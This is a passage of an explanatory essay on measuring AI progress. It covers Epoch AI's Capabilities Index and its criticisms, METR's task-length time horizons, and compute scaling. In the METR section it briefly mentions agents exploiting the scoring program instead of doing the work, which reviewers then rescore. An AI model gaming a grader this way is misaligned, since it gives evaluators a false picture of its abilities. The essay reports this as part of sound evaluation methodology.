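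The index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and tests with known faults so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower three tiers, so a raw score of 28.5% there counts as 50%.

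When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch keeps the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But this gives some advantage to models that people have tested at more settings.

### How well one number fits, and where the frontier is

In the paper, the fitted formula accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Part of that accuracy comes from knowing which benchmarks are easy and which are hard. Within a single benchmark, which is a tougher check, the formula accounts on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. One number per model therefore predicts scores well, but not nearly well enough to replace testing.

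Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. The table shows some of the values Epoch calculated from its data of 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
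| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their values. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. The last four models in the table are within 1.5 points of one another and their intervals are about 6 points wide, so the index is little basis for ranking them. Fable 5 is 12.5 points above GPT-5, a gap much larger than the uncertainty. By the formula, a gain of that size should raise a model's score from 59% to 80% on WeirdML and from 72% to 97% on ARC-AGI.

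The intervals don't cover everything that can change a model's value. Epoch fits all the models together, so new data on some models can shift the values of others whose benchmark scores haven't changed. In an early release of the index, with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its better setting was 7.5 points below GPT-5. By September 2026 it was 3.1 points below. In between, Epoch had added data and changed both its fitting method and its way of combining settings, so the shift has several possible causes.

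### Whether equal steps are equal gains

On the index, GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points higher than GPT-4, and Fable 5 scores 12.5 points higher than GPT-5. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. If that's right, the two gains were about equally impressive, a comparison that can't be made with a single benchmark.

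Lewis objects that these distances come from the choice of curve. The logistic function makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%, and Epoch chose that function mainly because it is simple and conventional. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve on which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stop. On that curve, the first gain (23 points) is more than three times the second (7 points). Both curves fit the scores about equally well. The straight-line curve accounts for 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve for 86.4%, while another common measure of fit puts the logistic slightly ahead.

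The choice of curve doesn't matter much for most purposes. The two curves nearly agree in the middle of the range, where the gap from 27% to 88% is 3 times the gap from 27% to 50% on one and 2.7 times on the other. Most models also have several mid-range scores, which fix their position on the scale. Lewis accepts that a different curve would mostly change fine details, such as the size of the step between two neighbouring releases.

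His deeper objection is to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. We could relabel the fitted index so that capability doubles every 10 points. If GPT-4 is 1 on the new scale, GPT-4.5 is 2.2, GPT-5 is 5.2 and Fable 5 is 12.4. The step from GPT-5 to Fable 5 is then 7.2, about six times the 1.2 step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Every predicted score stays the same, and the only loss is that the benchmarks' curves no longer share a simple shape.

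So the case for equal steps depends on how strong the evidence is for that shared shape. If dozens of very different benchmarks all followed the same curve closely, a scale that brought out this regularity would have a good claim to be the natural one. But the benchmarks follow it only roughly, typically missing by 10 points, and many have few scores in the regions where competing shapes would differ. Lewis points out that if each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

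### Benchmarks built around the models of the day

A second problem is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the index measures different skills at different points on its scale. Its easier benchmarks include HellaSwag, which asks models to finish short passages, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. Many of its recent ones, such as FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index, test long pieces of coding or professional work. A ten-point gain largely reflects better reading and general knowledge near the bottom of the scale, but better programming, mathematics and multi-step work near the top, which makes it hard to treat the two gains as equal amounts of one thing.

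Lewis adds that the choice of new tests can favour certain models. If testers add a batch of hard coding benchmarks, a model unusually good at coding will rise on the scale, partly because "general capability" now includes more coding. He also found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. He suggests this might help explain an apparent acceleration in the index around that time, but describes his evidence as far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be better at separating models, in which case the fit handles them correctly.

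A related problem is that similar benchmarks can get too much weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make the fit count it twice. This concern applies to the current list, which has separate entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The tests in each pair are different, but they're probably more alike than two benchmarks picked at random.

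### Sparse overlap

Distant models also share few benchmarks. The paper had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for its 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth. People rarely run GSM8K on a new frontier model or FrontierMath on a model from early 2023, because they already know roughly what would happen, so the missing scores are not random. The comparison between GPT-4 and Fable 5 therefore relies on a chain of models in between, like the one in the worked example, and each link adds some error.

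Difficulty estimates are especially unreliable for the newest benchmarks. When all the models score near zero on a test, the fit shows that the test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Lewis compares Epoch's attempt to put benchmarks on one scale with human testing, which has far more data. A question bank for people may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. Even so, specialists have had great trouble joining tests for different school years into one scale. Children's progress seems to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method, and there is little basis for deciding which result is right.

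Anthropic ran into the problem when it built its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, the company combined Epoch's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been scored on both sets of tests, so Anthropic's values aren't comparable with Epoch's, although both use the same basic method.

### Epoch's defence

Epoch concedes much of this. It says the index's absolute values are meaningless and warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. Its claim is about comparisons between models, and Ho and colleagues checked in several ways how much these comparisons depend on their own choices.

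They dropped a random subset of the benchmarks and refitted the rest, repeating this 100 times. The frontier rose by 0.55 of the paper's units per year in the full data, and by between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the refits. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference. These results are evidence against the worry that one or two odd tests determine the index. They are weaker evidence against Lewis's criticism, because every refit used the same curve and drew on benchmarks built in the same way.

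Ho and colleagues also checked for gaming by splitting recent benchmarks into those that leading companies report in their own publications and those that they don't, on the theory that companies train harder for the ones they report. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about 3 index points or a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits often produced differences nearly as large, so this is weak evidence of gaming at most. But with only about ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

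Companies may also publish only their flattering scores. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. It still sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

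These answers make the index a fairly reliable guide to which models do better on the kinds of benchmarks people build, and to which gaps are large. For example, a 12-point step is clearly bigger than a 2-point step. But we can't tell from the data whether the 12-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5 represents about as much improvement as the 11-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

### What one number hides

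A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and mostly they do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models, since Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The rankings could agree much less among models released in the same month.

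Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the shared factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation, which is the general capability that the index measures. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".

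The same pattern appears in the errors of the original fit. Claude models do better than their capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. Two models with the same index value can therefore differ in ways that matter a lot to someone who needs a particular skill.

The second factor is also relevant to why a general factor exists. Models might have one deep ability that raises every score when it improves, or many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding doesn't seem to have brought equal gains in mathematics. If the abilities are separate, a rise in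 the index shows that developers improved many of the skills that benchmarks cover, but it is weaker evidence of improvement in skills that nobody trained or tested.

Epoch offers separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates a model's capability from the mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 for the cybersecurity version. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its score on the general index barely changed.

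The single scale works worst when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse, so no single ordering of difficulty can fit both groups. An August 2026 version of the index avoids this problem by using four abilities instead of one, and it includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The abilities are named for the kinds of benchmarks that define them: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question answering.

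The best models scored above every human group on the science axis, although its tests mainly reward breadth of recall. They were about level with skilled generalists on long tasks, and on fluid intelligence they had probably passed average people but not experts. The fluid intelligence result is already out of date, because GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 a few days later. Humans appear to lead in legacy question answering only because nobody had run those old tests on frontier models.

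Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one, but they were harder to estimate. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the fit initially settled on different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The assumption about model families is reasonable, but it complicates measuring progress between generations, because when a new model has few scores, part of its apparent gain over its predecessor comes from the assumption that it improved.

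## Measuring progress by the length of tasks a model can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress in the working time of a skilled person. Unlike a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is a familiar unit with a meaning outside the measure itself. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR justified it in a 2025 announcement of the same title, arguing that longer tasks should be harder for agents because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

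The chart of time horizons against release dates is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the New York Times has compared it to Moore's law and that it helped the campaign to slow AI development. The time horizons are statistical estimates that depend on a complex method, and by the spring of 2026 that method was reaching its limits.

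### Timing the people, then testing the models

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 mostly longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and five research problems from a collection called RE-Bench. The tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with instructions such as "implement this function" or "train this classifier", and a program scores the result.

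To find out how long each task takes humans, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. People typically make about four attempts at each task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no usable measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, and METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

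Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, inside a harness that gives it tools. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. Every run ultimately counts as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The slope, b, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve, but with a fitted difficulty instead of the logarithm of human time. METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

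### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, a probability of 77%.

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

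The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Raising the log-odds from zero to that level takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length, and 4 hours halved 2.3 times is 48 minutes.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If the log-odds fell by only 0.4 per doubling, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to 22 minutes. Real models can have slopes that shallow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.4.

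### Common misreadings

The hours in a 4-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long a model can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less. It is easy to mistake the horizon for the model's own working time. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, for example, introduces METR as a group that tests "how long" AI systems "can autonomously handle" difficult tasks.

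A model with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours may always solve some 4-hour tasks and always fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belongs to is often more useful than knowing its length.

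The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR's contractors start each task without prior context, so METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer 2 hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. The figure applies to software tasks. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

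### How fast the horizon has doubled

In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which curves upward faster than an exponential. As with Epoch's index, the estimates of each model's horizon don't use release dates, so the trend isn't built in.

Later models matched or exceeded the trend. Lee lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

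In January 2026, METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with the 228-task one, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

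The version 1.1 figure for the period since 2019 uses the first suite's estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Because of this shared data, the agreement in the top row is less impressive than it looks.

The other two rows both show faster growth on the new suite, although the models had not changed. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. From the GPT-4 of March 2023 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulties among the added tasks, which is hard to avoid without a strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new suite better overall. The 95% intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap substantially, at 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107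 to 161 days on the new one.

The starting date affects the estimated growth rate even more than the suite does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* raised the possibility that growth had been faster since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this at the time. The tenfold growth in that title falls between the last two rows of the table. "Exponential" growth in horizons could therefore mean anything from less than fourfold to seventeenfold a year, so anyone who claims it should give the period and the suite.

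METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models without that assumption. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, which is a good reason to take the finding seriously. GPT-4's horizon is 4 minutes and o1's is 40, near opposite ends of the flat range, so the gain between them was probably smaller than it looks on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

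### Running out of long tasks

To place a model on this scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Version 1.1 still had only 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for just five of them, and the other 26 times were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours.

The new task suite was just about adequate for measuring Opus 4.5, which had an estimate of 320 minutes and a 95% interval from 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as METR's longest task. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate, although Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Lee reports that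 David Rein of METR publicly warned people to take the noise seriously.

It's still fairly safe to say that Opus 4.6 was the better of the two. METR's intervals account for the chance that a different set of tasks could have been drawn, but both models attempted the same tasks, so much of the error is shared. It's unclear from the data how much better Opus 4.6 was.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By early March, the estimated longest horizon was already 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra doesn't take the figure literally, but she still concludes that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

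With so few failures at the top of the range, the estimated horizon also depends more and more on how METR analyses the results. Until March 2026, METR's curve fit mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. For a strong model, a curve that is too shallow crosses the 50% line at too long a task length, so the error inflated recent horizons. Removing the penalty cut those horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. METR then examined how other analysis choices would change the corrected figure for Opus 4.6.

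| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Noise in human times taken into account | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with noise taken into account | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because giving a model credit for tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them on five-minute tasks flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR counted these failures as successes, the curve became steeper, the 50% horizon fell, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

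METR first reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The Decoder noted that older models had scored about the same and concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". That may be partly true, but the penalty and the slips both lower 80% horizons, so some of the gap between 27 minutes and nearly 5 hours probably came from the fit.

The rows for private tasks leave out the 34 tasks METR has made public. For most models, this changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, almost entirely because it did well on RE-Bench. Its success rate was 100% on one of those problems, up from zero for Opus 4.5, and 86% on another, up from 25%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

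The issue METR is least certain about is noise in the human times. It calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks listed as longest are likely to have overstated lengths, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. To correct for this, METR adds more noise to the data, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to zero noise. That extrapolation is rather ambitious, and METR says it can't rule out a true reduction in frontier models' horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

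All of these alternatives fall within the published interval, which is very wide. Most of them are below 12 hours, however, so that estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Faster, Please! puts the model's result at roughly 16 hours, at that limit. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart ends there, so it can't show how much progress Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra added.

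### Longer tasks, and a horizon in dollars

METR published a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. The report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that require judgement.

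Newsroom America also says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated from a different task suite and a shorter period, so the comparison with the new results needs some care.

Much longer tasks give METR a way to find where the best models fail, but it is harder to measure how long those tasks take people. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive, so it's tempting to rely on estimates. If an estimate for a 100-hour task is as uncertain as the ones METR has checked, the true length could easily be 25 hours or 400. An error of two doublings in either direction equals nearly nine months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. Averaging over many tasks would cancel some of this error, but it would not correct a shared tendency to guess too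 high or too low.

METR has also tried a measure that needs no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. The budget includes labour, the AI's running costs and computing power for experiments.

The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated, partly from interviews with two leading contributors, that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained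 about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

A model can't saturate this kind of test by passing every task, because small further speedups are always possible. But the test covers only one contest, and the human effort it relies on as a measure is very uncertain. It also gets harder as volunteers use up the easy improvements, so a model tested next year against a better record would face a harder problem.

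### Clean tasks, a small sample and a 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived, that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that readers give too much weight to a 50% success rate.

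METR largely accepts the point about the tasks. Witkin's evidence comes from the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which lists systematic differences between the test and real work. A program must be able to score every answer, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to ration a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR adds that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

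This is a serious objection to reading "8 hours" as a working day of somebody's job, and METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It is a weaker objection to the trend. If messiness cut every model's horizon to a tenth, the doubling time would stay the same. But nobody has shown that the reduction is constant, and it could grow as developers train models on work that a program can score. Company data will help show whether it is constant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, and Naam contends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such figures and extrapolations of METR's chart is widening.

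Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who attempted the software tasks have more experience than the rest. But the sample is small and may not be typical, with only about four attempts per task, some of them failures. The effect on the results depends on the kind of error. If the contractors are uniformly twice as slow as a specialist who knows the codebase, every task length and horizon is twice what it would be with specialists, but the growth rate is the same. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long for this reason.

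Errors that vary with task length are worse because they distort the trend. At least two such errors have opposite effects. METR averages only successful attempts, and the people who finish a very hard task are probably the faster ones, which would make hard tasks look shorter than they are. But when time estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high. The net effect is unknown because METR hasn't yet modeled failed human attempts, though it says it would like to.

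A 50% success rate is a low bar, since few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Witkin acknowledges have grown at a similar rate from a much lower level. His readers may reasonably want a 99% horizon, which would be about 70 seconds in the worked example above. METR doesn't report one because measuring such short horizons would require many very short tasks, and human times on those are hard to measure reliably. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if one in a hundred is broken, even a flawless model can't score above 99%. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but it hasn't measured it.

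How much the required success rate matters in practice depends on how hard the work is to check. If an automated test can show within seconds whether code works, a model that succeeds half the time is useful, because the user can discard the failures and run it again. If finding a mistake takes an expert all afternoon, even the 80% horizon may overstate the length of tasks for which the model is useful.

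## Whether progress is better described in orders of magnitude

METR's chart of time horizons often has a logarithmic axis, on which every step of the same height multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Many people who follow AI describe all progress this way, in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. But "ten times better" can mean that a developer used ten times as much computation to train the new model, or that the model makes a tenth as many errors, can finish tasks ten times as long, or gets an old result for a tenth of the price. Each of these claims is well defined, because computation, errors, hours and dollars all have a true zero, but one can easily be true of a model when the other three are false.

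### Counting inputs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He started with compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training a model. By the estimates he used, GPT-4 (2023) took 3,000 to 10,000 times as many operations to train as GPT-2 (2019), an increase of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.

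Better algorithms also help, because they get the same performance from less compute. Effective compute combines the two as the amount of compute an older method would have needed to match the new model. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and a new method that needs a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows 30-fold. In orders of magnitude, the two factors add, with 1 from the compute and about 0.5 from the method.

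Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude each year, or together about a factor of ten. He counted 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and argued that another jump of that size could plausibly produce models that do the work of an AI researcher.

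People can check the growth in inputs, at least roughly, but it is much harder to check whether equal numbers of orders of magnitude bring equal jumps in ability. That would require an interval scale of ability, and Aschenbrenner instead compares models with children, a comparison he calls highly imperfect.

Effective compute is also much less certain than raw compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of algorithms from their capability scale, using the formula

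C = k ln F + b.

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by 0.39 units, or about 9 points on Epoch's public index. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But k was 0.20 in one family and 0.12 in another, and the full range for that yearly factor is from 1, which means no algorithmic progress, to 50. If raw compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute could be growing between fourfold and 200-fold a year.

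Improvements that developers make after the main training run are hard to include in this count. Aschenbrenner calls them "unhobbling", and his examples include training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and tool use. He cites a finding that feedback made a small model as popular with human raters as one more than 100 times larger, and he puts the benefit of step-by-step reasoning on maths problems at more than tenfold. The multiplier depends on the test, so there is no single amount of effective compute to add. On METR's early agent tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 20% at release and nearly 40% with later training and tools on the same base model.

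Even a perfect figure for effective compute would not show how much better a model is. Lewis imagines a future model that matches Claude Mythos with a tenth of the compute. It would be ten times as efficient, but giving it as much compute as Mythos had wouldn't necessarily make it ten times as capable.

### What ten times the compute buys

The best-known evidence on the returns to compute is about a language model's loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of only 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

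In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that accuracy improves remarkably little with added compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. He also objects to charts like OpenAI's for its o1 model, where maths scores rise in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. Each step along that axis takes ten times as much compute as the one before, although the line looks like steady progress. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as their predecessors, and Ord remarks that in any other area of life people would expect a visible improvement for 70 times the resources.

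According to Ord, better algorithms cut the resources needed to reach each point on the curve by about two-thirds every year, but they don't change this exponent, so the curve stays just as steep. He accepts that progress per year has been impressive and that real-world benefits may grow much faster than technical measures do, but he considers progress per unit of resources poor.

How poor the return on compute looks depends partly on the unit. In Ord's example, a million times as much compute halves the loss from 6 to 3. This raises the model's typical probability for the right next word about twentyfold, from e^(−6), about 0.25%, to e^(−3), about 5%. Whether to call this result "twice as good" or "twenty times as good" is a matter of convention, though returns diminish on both measures.

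Ord wrote this in January 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, and into letting models reason longer before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. Weak returns on the 2020 curve evidently didn't hold back overall progress.

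Ord updated his view in February 2026, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He accepted that new ways of using compute might keep appearing, each taking over as gains from the last one level off. But he still considered all the existing ones inefficient, and thought scaling would contribute roughly half as much to AI progress as it had before. He expected progress to slow a bit in 2026 and appreciably from 2027. METR was still reporting rapid improvement in November 2026, and it is too early to judge the prediction for 2027.

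### Fewer errors and longer chains

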